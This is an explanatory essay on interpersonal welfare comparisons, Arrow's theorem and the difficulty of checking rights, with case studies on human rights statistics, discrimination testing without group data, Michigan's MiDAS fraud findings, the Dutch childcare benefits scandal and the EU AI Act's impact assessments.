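A council that knows only what people would choose, including their choices between gambles, has the information in the third row. It can't say that Ann's gain is twice Ben's loss, because tripling Ben's numbers makes his loss larger than her gain. It also can't say that Ann is worse off than Ben under the old network, because adding 10 to her numbers puts her at 14 and Ben at 7.

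Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that utilitarians need to compare only differences, not levels. Someone who judges a society by its worst-off member needs to compare only levels. If levels are comparable, that person prefers the town's new network, because it raises the lowest level from 4 to 6.

With a shared zero, the council can multiply utilities instead of adding them, provided they are all positive. The product rises from 4 × 7 = 28 under the old network to 6 × 6 = 36 under the new one. Tripling Ben's numbers gives 84 and 108, so the new network still wins. But if Ann's zero lay 100 points lower, her numbers would be 104 and 106, the products would be 728 and 636, and the old network would win. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a paper on sharing out cuts in electricity generation, notes that which formula for social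 welfare one can use depends on how one assumes utilities can be compared between people.

Harsanyi also shows how comparisons of levels can provide an exchange rate. If the council already knows the relative sizes of each person's own gains, it needs only two situations in which Ann and Ben are equally well off. Suppose Ann at 2 is as well off as Ben at 4, and they are also equally well off when both are at 8. Then 6 of her units are worth 4 of his, so Ben's loss of 1 is worth 1.5 of Ann's units. Her gain of 2 is larger, so the new network is better on this comparison. Most proposals for comparing people are in effect ways of finding two such matches.

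### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed with Robbins that comparisons of utility had no meaning. In 1951 he asked whether a society could manage without them. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into one ranking for society, with no gaps and no circles. The rule had to meet four conditions:

- it works whatever rankings people have;
- if everyone is better off under one option than another, it puts that option higher;
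- how it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- there is no dictator, whose strict preference always becomes society's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and we know only each person's order.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose someone proposes a mixed network as a compromise. Ann ranks the new network first, the mixed one second and the old one last. Ben ranks them mixed, old, new, and their neighbour Cath ranks them old, new, mixed. By two votes to one, new beats mixed, mixed beats old, and old beats new, so majority voting gives no overall ranking. Awarding points for first, second and third place avoids this circle, but then the ranking of old and new can depend on where people rank the mixed network, which violates the third condition.

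With only two networks, majority voting meets all the conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a vote in the town. But a vote doesn't measure how much people gain or lose. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) stressed that votes don't directly compare different people's well-being.

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we know the relative sizes of each person's gains and losses but can't compare one person's with another's (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). Without such comparisons, a rule for ranking outcomes must give the same answer when we rescale one person's utilities, and adding up utilities fails that test.

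Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if we can compare utilities between people. Suppose we can compare levels of utility, and we rank options by how well off the worst-off person is. This rule can rank the options whatever people's utilities are. It favors an option that makes everyone better off, because that option also raises the lowest level of utility. Its ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. There is no dictator, because different people can be worst off in different cases. If we could compare differences in utility between people, we could add up utilities instead. In List's table, rules that meet Arrow's conditions exist for exactly the rows with at least one "Yes".

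Another response is to accept gaps in society's ranking, but these gaps are very large if we can't compare one person's gain with another's loss. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) notes that if the rule also treats people impartially and avoids circular rankings, everyone gets a kind of veto. If 49,999 residents preferred the new network and one preferred the old, the council could not call the new one better.

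Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames Arrow's third condition. In his example, five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a terrible death. Under y, those four get 1,000 toys each and doctors cure the fifth. Four of the five prefer x, and Arrow's condition lets us consider only how the children rank x and y. If we also learn how each child would rank their own death, we can see that four of them have very little at stake and the fifth has a great deal.

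### Everyone's best at 1 and worst at 0

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use Pearce's example to argue for considering such further options. They relax Arrow's restrictions on information in a particular way and prove that only one kind of rule then meets their other conditions. This kind of rule gives each person's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0, scores the others in between according to the person's choices between gambles, and adds up each option's scores across people.

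Suppose Ann's scale runs from 0 for the worst life she could have to 10 for the best, and Ben's runs from 2 to 12. Each person's welfare is measured as their distance from the bottom of their scale, divided by the scale's length. If Ann moves from 4 to 6, her welfare rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If Ben moves from 7 to 6, his falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the total rises from 0.9 to 1.0. Tripling Ben's numbers also triples the length of his scale, so the result doesn't change.

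The result depends heavily on which options set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag derive one version that uses all possible options and another that uses only those on the menu. If the menu contains just the two networks, each resident gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule reduces to a majority vote, and Ann and Ben tie. Adding the option of no buses, which would put Ann at 1 and Ben at 5, makes Ann's gain from the new network 2/5 = 0.4 and Ben's loss 1/2 = 0.5, so the old network wins. An option that nobody wants has then decided the result in favour of Ben, who has the least at stake.

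Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who thinks welfare is just getting what you want must accept the version of the rule with the widest scale, whether or not they find it fair. If Ann and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any of what they want. To say that Ann is still worse off than Ben, we would need to consider something other than their preferences, such as how miserable she feels. The same reasoning applies when both are at the top.

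Hausman took this as a reason to reject that view of welfare, because the rule gives implausible results. For example, someone who can imagine extraordinary bliss counts as worse off under the rule than a neighbour with the same life and less imagination. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) replied that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. Weintraub added that requiring a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible theories.

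Sevilla objects to the rule with the example of two men who each have their best option. One of them, John, is depressed, and the other is happy, yet the rule counts them as equally well off. To deny that John's best option could leave him depressed, a defender would have to make a claim about how choices relate to feelings, but the rule was meant to work without knowledge of feelings.

Some supporters defend the rule as a fair procedure. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reports that the economist Edi Karni justified the 0-to-1 scale with an impartiality condition. Giving everyone a scale of the same length may well be a fair way to make a decision, but it isn't evidence that Ann and Ben have the same amount to gain from life.

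### Standing in another person's place

Harsanyi starts with an everyday example. You have a ticket to a Mozart concert that you can't attend, and you want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To choose, you try to imagine hearing the concert with each friend's tastes.

He writes this as

Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Aᵢ describes person i's circumstances and Rᵢ the psychological characteristics that explain i's tastes, including the effects of genes, education and experience. V is a single function for everybody, because the same psychological laws apply to everybody. If Ben wants to know how bad Ann's twelve-minute walk is, it isn't enough to imagine taking it himself. He has to imagine taking it with her hip, her patience and her feelings about rain.

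Extended preferences are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. If everyone agreed on V, everyone would agree on all the comparisons. Harsanyi concedes that we know very little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But he thinks a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He has serious doubts only about unusual cases, such as whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

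Sevilla objects that Harsanyi's imagined sympathy could mean two things. It might mean that Ben, imagining himself as Ann, would choose whatever she would choose. He would then learn nothing beyond her choices, and his numbers could still be tripled. Or it might mean that he would feel what she feels. That would solve the problem, but Robbins questioned whether anyone can know what another person feels. Perhaps Ben can learn a lot about the walk by talking to Ann, but he can't check whether he has imagined her discomfort as being as strong as it is.

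In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) think that extended preferences make more sense than critics have supposed, but doubt that they can help someone who equates welfare with getting what one wants. Depending on the details, the resulting theory conflicts with the ordinary version of that view, allows too few comparisons, or has other odd implications.

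### Matching brains

Sevilla proposes looking for the missing information in the brain. He holds that every type of mental state corresponds to a type of brain state, so two people with identical brain states must have identical feelings. Even a slight difference in the strength of a pain would require a difference in the brain. In principle, a scientist could match moments in Ann's life with moments in Ben's that feel equally good or bad, and use these matches to find the exchange rate between their welfare.

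Robbins would say that a brain scan tests the brain, not satisfaction. Sevilla answers that laws connect feelings to brain states, while feelings are only loosely related to behaviour. On this view, anyone in pain must have the corresponding brain state, even though a person can say "Ouch!" without being in pain.

Those laws are hard to discover. As with the brain patterns for pain, the evidence comes from people's own reports, though Sevilla thinks reports made in laboratories are more trustworthy. The researcher still has to assume that a pain Ann calls a 7 is as bad as one Ben calls a 7. No two people's brains are exactly alike, so someone must also decide which differences affect how a person feels.

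Sevilla also thinks it may take centuries before science can read minds precisely enough for this purpose. He doesn't know whether a person has an overall attitude towards their life that a scientist could measure, since people may care about their work, family and health in ways that don't combine into one attitude. The proposal gives a good reason to think there are facts about who feels more, but the council can't yet use it to find out what they are.

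### Settling it by convention

In *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, Rossi (2006) discusses an example in which two children have to share a can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. His sister Eve mildly prefers tomato soup but will eat either. They agree on clam chowder. People settle such questions every day without scanning anyone's brain, which suggests that they use some standard.

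List thinks that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, and that the comparison doesn't have to come from evidence. He draws a parallel with translation, using an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. When a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, we translate the word as "rabbit". But it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always present together. Quine thought that no evidence about the speaker's behaviour could decide between such translations. People translate anyway, relying on conventions and on a preference for simple accounts.

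List argues that comparisons of utility can likewise go beyond the evidence without being impossible. Even if the council had a perfect record of everyone's choices, facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity, that record would be consistent with Ben feeling everything ten times as strongly as Ann and showing each feeling a tenth as much. List suggests two ways to rule out such possibilities.

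The council could choose two situations and treat each one as equally good for everyone. For example, it could score being unable to reach food or a doctor at 0 and being able to go anywhere in town within twenty minutes at 10, then use each resident's choices between gambles to score everything else. It would then have decided, for ethical reasons, which lives to treat as equally good.

The other way is to assume a fixed link between welfare and something observable. If two people show the same signs of distress, the council treats them as equally distressed. Some people believe this is literally true. Others, including Harsanyi, defend it as good scientific method, because we shouldn't assume hidden differences between people without evidence.

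Rossi challenges that defence. Supposing that Adam and Eve feel equally strongly when they behave alike doesn't help us predict or explain what either of them does, since each acts on the relative strength of their own preferences. It doesn't make the theory simpler either. A sceptic can decline to compare their feelings at all, which requires fewer assumptions than supposing they are equal, and needn't claim that Adam feels ten times as much as Eve. Rossi adds that people's readiness to make such comparisons shows only that they believe they can.

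This is a strong objection to treating the convention as a discovery. It weakens List's main claim less, because a town may need a convention even if no science requires one. Robbins would probably have agreed, since he accepted equal capacity for satisfaction on the same terms. But people can adopt different conventions, and the choice between them may decide the result.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable when a single unit can measure all of them. Suppose the value Ann places on an extra hour of free time, or on an extra dollar, doesn't depend on how many hours and dollars she already has, and the same is true of Ben. Hours and dollars then both meet the formal requirements for such a unit, but the choice between them can change the result. If Ann would give up 2 hours for the new network and Ben would give up 1 hour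 to keep the old one, the new network wins when measured in hours. But if Ann values an hour at $5 and Ben values one at $30, her gain is worth $10 and his loss $30, so the old network wins when measured in dollars.

Caradonna and Raines show that several units of utility can fit the same preferences but lead to different social rankings, so choosing between them takes further economic or ethical judgement. For people who choose consistently between gambles, adding up 0-to-1 scores and multiplying utilities both amount to adding comparable utilities, but in different units. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that any of these units measures how people feel.

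### Rough exchange rates

The council may not need to know exactly how one person's gain compares with another's loss. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen observed that economists had considered only two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He worked out which judgments are possible when it is partly comparable.

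His best-known example is the burning of Rome. We can be confident that any pleasure the emperor Nero got from the fire was smaller than the other Romans' total loss, even though we can't compare their feelings exactly. If Nero gained 100 units and 100,000 Romans lost 1 unit each, the fire would have raised total welfare only if one of Nero's units was worth more than 1,000 of theirs. Hardly anyone would take that possibility seriously, although Jevons was right that no observation strictly excludes it.

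For Ann and Ben, let one of Ben's units be worth k of Ann's. Moving to the new network changes the total, in Ann's units, by

2 − k.

The new network is better if k is below 2, the old one is better if k is above 2, and the two are equally good if k is exactly 2. Leaving the numbers as they were meant k = 1, and tripling Ben's meant k = 3. If the council is confident that k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, it can call the new network better without knowing k exactly. If it can only say that k lies between 0.5 and 3, it can't tell which network is better.

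Narrower limits settle more cases. Pivato (2010) explains in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that even crude limits let us rank many more pairs of options than the principle that a change is better only when nobody loses. They are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

Pivato finds evidence for such limits in ordinary judgement. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off by any plausible standard. People also compare themselves with their past and future selves, who can be very different from them, when they decide whether to start therapy or save for old age. This suggests some ability to compare different minds, although nobody can remember another person's experiences as they can their own. Sen also cites the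 philosopher Donald Davidson's point that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own.

When the limits don't settle which network is better, there may still be a true exchange rate that the council doesn't know. In that case, one network is better or the two are equally good. Or there may be no true rate within the limits, which would make the networks incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) challenges the idea that outcomes can be incomparable, including when the reason is that some people gain and others lose.

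The method also works for larger groups. In the earlier pleasure figures, 12,000 riders gained 2 points each and 3,000 lost 5 each. Suppose the council doesn't know exactly how much weight to give each rider's points, but is sure the right weight is between 0.8 and 1.25. In the worst case for the new network, every gain is weighted at 0.8 and every loss at 1.25. The gains then total 19,200 and the losses 18,750, so the new network is better even though the council can't compare any two riders exactly. If the weights could be as low as 0.75, the gains might total only 18,000, which is less than the losses, so neither network would be better under every possible set of weights.

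## Is it easier to tell whether rights have been respected?

A councillor who judges outcomes by rights doesn't need to weigh Ann's welfare against Ben's. Suppose the 200 residents with disabilities have a right to a bus stop within 300 metres of home. The council can measure each resident's distance on a map and count how many are over the limit. It doesn't have to know how much anyone enjoys riding the bus, or whether a resident 310 metres away minds the distance more than one 400 metres away.

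People can also claim their rights. A resident who has lost her stop can complain, and the council can look into her case without finding out how the other 49,999 are doing. Total welfare depends on everybody, including people who never complain.

Gips thought a robot might follow a list such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise".

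Some rules look only at the act. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote a program that applies Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells people to act only on principles that everyone could act on. The program represents a principle as

(C, A, G),

meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". It then considers a world in which everybody follows the principle. If the act would no longer achieve its goal there, the program prohibits it.

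For example, a councillor short of votes promises to keep a bus route without intending to. If every politician short of votes did this, voters would stop believing such promises, which would then win no votes. The principle fails the test whether the councillor deceives one resident or 50,000. As Singh points out, an act that affects a million people has the same representation as an act that affects one, while a program that adds up consequences needs more time and memory as the number of people grows.

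However, this is a test of acts, and the council wants to compare outcomes. Even after it knows that the promise was wrong, it has to look at the people again to find out which network leaves more of them with their rights intact.

The test also depends on how someone describes the act. In one of Singh's examples, a man adopts the principle of lying for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. The principle passes because hardly anyone has that name, so people would still believe each other. To rule it out, someone has to decide that the name is irrelevant. Singh leaves open this problem and the more general one of how to describe a real situation as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. If a military drone is about to bomb a weapons factory, for instance, someone has to decide whether its principle should mention the hospital next door.

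### Facts that nobody can see

In Singh's program, a lie and a joke can be the same false sentence. A liar needs somebody to believe it and a joker doesn't, but we can't observe this difference in goals directly, just as we can't observe pleasure directly.

Many rights depend on facts that are hard to observe. If workmen dig up a front garden to build a bus shelter, a photograph of the hole won't show whether the owner agreed or whether anyone put pressure on her. A driver who passes a man in a wheelchair may have refused to stop or may not have seen him. If a woman loses her job after her bus stop closes, the council owes her compensation only if she would otherwise have kept the job, which nobody can observe.

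People also disagree about which rights exist. One councillor may think that every taxpayer has a right to some bus service, and another that residents have a right only to equal treatment. Even when people agree on which rights exist, those rights can conflict, as when a ramp for wheelchair users needs a strip of a neighbour's garden. Gert would allow people to break a rule when an impartial rational person could publicly advocate allowing it. Gips found this reasonable "but tough to implement".

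Counting violations can also bring back the problem of weights. Suppose the new network leaves 200 people 50 metres over the limit, while the old one leaves five people with no way to reach a hospital. The old network has far fewer violations, but many people would call it worse. To agree with them, the council has to compare how much the violations matter to different people, and it turned to rights partly to avoid such comparisons.

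So rights are easier to check when they concern something visible, such as the distance to a stop, and when one right clearly takes priority, though the council still has to find the violations.

### When better monitoring looks like more abuse

Suppose bus drivers wrongly turn away wheelchair users 400 times in a year, and victims report 10 percent of these cases, so the council records 40. The council then opens a telephone line for complaints and retrains its drivers. The next year there are only 200 cases, but victims report 60 percent of them, so the number the council records triples to 120 even though the abuse has halved.

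In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that something similar had happened to the world's human rights statistics. Most of these statistics come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Researchers read the reports and score each country on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. The average scores had barely changed in 35 years, although democracy had spread.

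According to Fariss, the reports had become stricter because monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places, and classified more acts as abuse. In the 1960s and 1970s, agents of the Guatemalan state often made members of the opposition disappear, but Amnesty didn't document this until 1976. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might in future count as torture.

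The State Department's reports on Guatemala also became much longer.

| Year of report | Words in the report | Words on torture | Score for torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 3,930 | 329 | Frequent |
| 1991 | 5,768 | 562 | Some |
| 2001 | 32,064 | 3,669 | Frequent |

The scores suggest that torture fell and then rose again. But the 2001 report had more than six times as many words on torture as the 1991 report, so the later score may partly reflect how much its writers knew and how strict they were.

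To separate the two, Fariss assumed that each country has a true level of respect for rights in each year, θ, which nobody observes. The chance that it gets a score of k or worse is

P(score ≤ k) = F(αₖ − βθ),

where F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is how closely the score follows θ. The cut point αₖ represents the standard, and a higher one makes bad scores more likely. Suppose that βθ is 1 and the cut point for "frequent torture" is −1. The chance of that score is F(−2), or about 12 percent. If the cut point later rises to 1, the chance becomes F(0), or 50 percent, although the country treats its prisoners exactly as before.

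Earlier models kept the cut points fixed, but Fariss let them vary from year to year. If every country improves by one unit of βθ and every cut point also rises by one, the chance of each rating stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the annual reports alone whether countries improved while monitors became stricter, or neither changed.

He therefore needed a fixed point of comparison, so he kept the cut points constant for five records of extreme events, such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Researchers update these records when new evidence appears, and a massacre is harder to hide than torture in a cell. In this model, estimated average respect for rights fell until the late 1970s and then rose. When the cut points were fixed for every record, the estimate stayed roughly flat. The new model also fitted the data much better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

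One detail counts in its favour. The standard for political imprisonment didn't change, which makes sense, because documenting political prisoners was Amnesty's original mission.

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) objected that the model gives great weight to rare mass killings and little to more common abuses such as torture. In their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, they replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers and still found a similar improvement. If they are right, the trend is mostly evidence that there were fewer massacres. A government could stop massacring people and go on torturing them, perhaps because torture attracts less attention.

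Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that the changing standard affects how monitors write reports, not how academics turn them into scores, which is where the critics had looked. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, support him. They used machine learning to study how the words in reports corresponded to scores, and found substantial evidence of bias over time. They also ran an experiment with the people who score the reports, and found no sign that the same report would get a different score at a later date. They concluded that the bias arises during monitoring and reporting.

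This is good evidence that the flat averages are misleading, but weaker evidence that torture has become rarer, because that conclusion still depends on whether torture and massacres rise and fall together.

More detail in a human rights report doesn't necessarily mean more abuse, according to Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?*, which describes another study of these reports. Nor does less detail necessarily mean less abuse. The reports the State Department published in August 2025 were about a third as long as the previous year's, according to an NPR analysis in WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*. They no longer covered unfair elections or restrictions on free assembly. Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) says they also omitted references to the rights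 of women and LGBTQ+ people that earlier versions had included for many countries. Anyone who scores the new reports by the old rules could find improvements that never happened.

### Testing for discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group

A right to equal treatment is harder to check than a right to a bus stop, because one person's file can't show whether the council would have treated someone from another group differently. The usual test is to compare how groups were treated, but a council that gives out discounted travel passes without recording applicants' ethnicity can't compare ethnic groups.

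One solution is to guess each applicant's race, as American regulators have done for car loans because the law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. The method starts with the applicant's surname and then adjusts for where she lives. Suppose 40 percent of people with her surname belong to a minority, and 6 percent of that minority and 2 percent of everyone else live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she belongs to the minority are (0.4 × 6) to (0.6 × 2), or two to one, so the probability is 67 percent.

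This can be a sensible guess about her and still give a biased answer about discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people apply from the east of town, where 80 percent of applicants belong to the minority, and 1,000 from the west, where 20 percent do. To keep the sums simple, assume surnames add no information. The council refuses 260 applicants in the east and 140 in the west.

An analyst could treat everyone in the east as minority and everyone in the west as majority. The refusal rates are then 26 and 14 percent, a gap of 12 points. Or she could count each eastern applicant as 0.8 of a minority applicant and each western one as 0.2. The minority's estimated refusal rate is then

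(0.8 × 260 + 0.2 × 140) / (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 23.6 percent.

The same sum for the majority gives 16.4 percent, so the gap is 7.2 points. The council could have produced exactly these refusals in at least two ways.

| What the council did | True gap | Gap from sorting people by area | Gap from weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused 30% of minority and 10% of majority applicants in both areas | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
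| Refused 26% in the east and 14% in the west, whatever their group | 7.2 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |

In the first case, the council discriminates directly and both methods miss much of it. In the second, the council treats neighbours alike, and sorting people by area exaggerates the gap. The weighted method is right only in the second case because it assumes that group makes no difference to the chances of people living in the same area, which is what a test for discrimination is supposed to check.

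Chen, Kallus and colleagues worked out the general formula in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). The weighted method's estimate of a group's refusal rate differs from the true rate by

−E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A = 1),

where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, Y is 1 for a refusal, and Z is the surname and address. If the council refuses minority applicants more often than their neighbours with similar names, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the first case above, the average covariance is 0.032 and half the applicants belong to the minority, so the estimate is 0.032/0.5 = 6.4 points too low. The true rate is 30 percent and the estimate was 23.6.

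Without further assumptions, the refusals in this example are compatible with anything from a 28-point gap in the minority's favour to a 40-point gap against it, and having more applicants wouldn't narrow that range. The town would do better to ask a random sample of applicants about their ethnicity and compare the answers with its decisions. Some people will reasonably object to such records, because officials could use them when deciding on applications. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the country's benefits office had processed applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

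### Forty thousand findings of fraud in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records, and when they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work. If someone didn't reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

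Fraud requires intent. A mismatch between two records can come from a typing error, an employer's mistake or an honest misunderstanding, so MiDAS was inferring intent, which it could not observe, from very little evidence.

The state stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after almost two years. The public didn't learn how often they were wrong until December 2016, when the agency had checked 22,427 of them and found errors in 93 percent. When the agency finished its review in August 2017, it had found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. This suggests that involving staff helped, but not nearly enough.

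That makes about 44,000 wrong findings. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. By then, some of the people the agency had accused had filed for bankruptcy.

These people had a right not to be punished for fraud without proper evidence and a fair chance to answer. Whether that right was respected sounds easy to check, and reviewers could do it by opening the files, but this took nearly two years after the automatic findings stopped. The individual right to complain did little to protect someone who didn't know about the accusation until the state took her tax refund.

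### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authorities treated parents as fraudsters for small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims. They often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The official scheme to compensate parents covers decisions about benefits as far back as 2005. The national ombudsman reported on one group of about 230 families in 2017, but a parliamentary committee didn't describe the scandal as a whole until December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

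That December, the government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. It chose a flat payment so that families wouldn't have to wait while officials worked out what each had lost.

The state still had to decide who was a victim. About 69,500 parents had registered by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the government's official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. Officials gave them a first check, a full assessment or both. According to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, officials had assessed all the registrations by the end of 2025, five years after the promise, with exceptions mainly for parents they struggled to reach.

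The Eerste Kamer (2026) published official answers to a question about how often compensation was larger than the actual damage, but they covered only what the state had paid. About 60 percent of recognised victims received exactly €30,000 after the full assessment. The average was about €40,400, so the others must have received around €56,000 on average. The total came to more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

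Parents who had lost more than this could claim additional damages, but individual review of these claims nearly broke down. By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had applied, and the government expected about 26,000. That month, the highest administrative court ruled that even fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. In July, the state secretary for finance told parliament that the committee assessing individual losses would need at least another ten to twenty years (Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026)).

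The government has therefore moved most claims to two faster routes. One is MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), an online service that uses fixed amounts for particular kinds of harm. The other is SGH, a foundation that listens to a parent's story and sets an amount. Parents who think the fixed amounts are too low can ask for an individual calculation, an option that opened in the summer of 2026. They have to show how large their loss was and make it plausible that losing the benefit caused it, for example that a mother who lost her house would otherwise have kept it.

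Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes three times as long as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month. Perhaps they want somebody to hear what happened to them, which a fixed amount can't provide. In September, SGH was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years even if no more arrived. The state secretary has set up a task force to speed things up.

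The recovery operation was still changing in October, when the government sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps and deadlines for municipal support and gives parents abroad the same conditions as those in the Netherlands (Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). Officials are also starting to reassess the files of the more than 2,000 children whom the authorities had removed from affected families. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) reports that the work will begin with a limited number of files. The government plans to apologise to the children in January 2027.

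People still disagree about who the victims were. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). If that is right, at least €600 million went to people who didn't qualify.

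The dispute is partly about old letters. Some parents lost their benefit because they hadn't answered a request for information. When the state couldn't show that it had sent the request, this could count in favour of recognising the parent as a victim. Records of what it sent do exist, but the Dutch Ministry of Finance replied that they prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. The ministry called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. It said the number could be settled only by assessing everyone again, including hearing each parent's story, and it refused to do this because of the distress and delay. No one will have to pay the money back.

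The ministry's refusal is humane, and it means that the true number of victims may never be known. It took about five years to decide whether the state had wronged each of 69,000 parents, but it would have taken decades to work out exactly how much each of 26,000 had lost. The yes-or-no question about a right was much easier to answer than the question about the size of a loss, but answering it was still slow, expensive and open to dispute.

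### Checking before the harm happens

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to most public bodies that use such systems, to private companies that provide public services, and to firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

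The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how anyone can complain. It then notifies the authority that supervises the market.

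If the town used AI to decide who qualifies for a discounted travel pass, it would probably have to carry out this assessment. Doing so could catch a mistake like Michigan's, since someone listing the groups at risk might think of people who no longer check their accounts. But the Act doesn't specify how likely or how serious a harm must be before it outweighs the benefits. The assessment also doesn't require anyone to check a sample of files afterwards and count the wrong decisions, which is how Michigan learned its error rate.

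The duty was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for these systems.

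## Why can't everyone simply be asked?

Checking whether the council has respected people's rights doesn't show how much everyone else gains or loses. To find that out, the council could ask every resident. Suppose planners draw up 20 candidate networks and each resident compares every pair. That takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 questions per resident, or 9.5 million for the whole town.

If a resident's answers are consistent, she can rank the networks with fewer questions by adding them to a sorted list one at a time. She compares each new network with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on until she finds its place. This ranks all 20 in at most 69 questions. Finding only her favourite takes 19. Doubling the town's population would double the total number of answers needed, but not the number each resident has to give.

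The problem gets much worse if a network can be any combination of 20 possible routes. Each route is either included or not, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 networks. A resident who spent ten seconds rating each one would need about 121 days without a break. Each added route doubles the number of networks, so with ten more routes she would need about 340 years. Adding residents increases the work far less, because each one adds only one questionnaire.

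She can't avoid this by rating each route separately, because routes affect each other's value. Two routes that meet at the station are worth more together than apart, since riders can change between them, while two that run down the same street are worth less. If the values of routes simply added up, 20 answers would be enough. If routes interacted only in pairs, she would need 210, one for each route and one for each pair. She would need far more if a combination of five or ten routes could have a value that can't be worked out from smaller combinations. Real bus networks are probably closer to the pairs case, but someone has to assume that before the council can send out the shorter questionnaire.

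Stenseke found the same pattern in choosing the best plan of action, even for someone who can look up the value of any plan in a single step. With 20 possible actions and plans of at most two, there are 210 plans to look up. If plans can be any length, each extra possible action roughly doubles the number. The number grows even faster if the order of the actions matters. For example, a town that closes its old bus routes before opening the new ones can leave people without a bus for a month. Four actions make 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. Twenty actions make more than six billion billion ordered plans.

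### Which of these limits depend on an unproved assumption

Stenseke assumes that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

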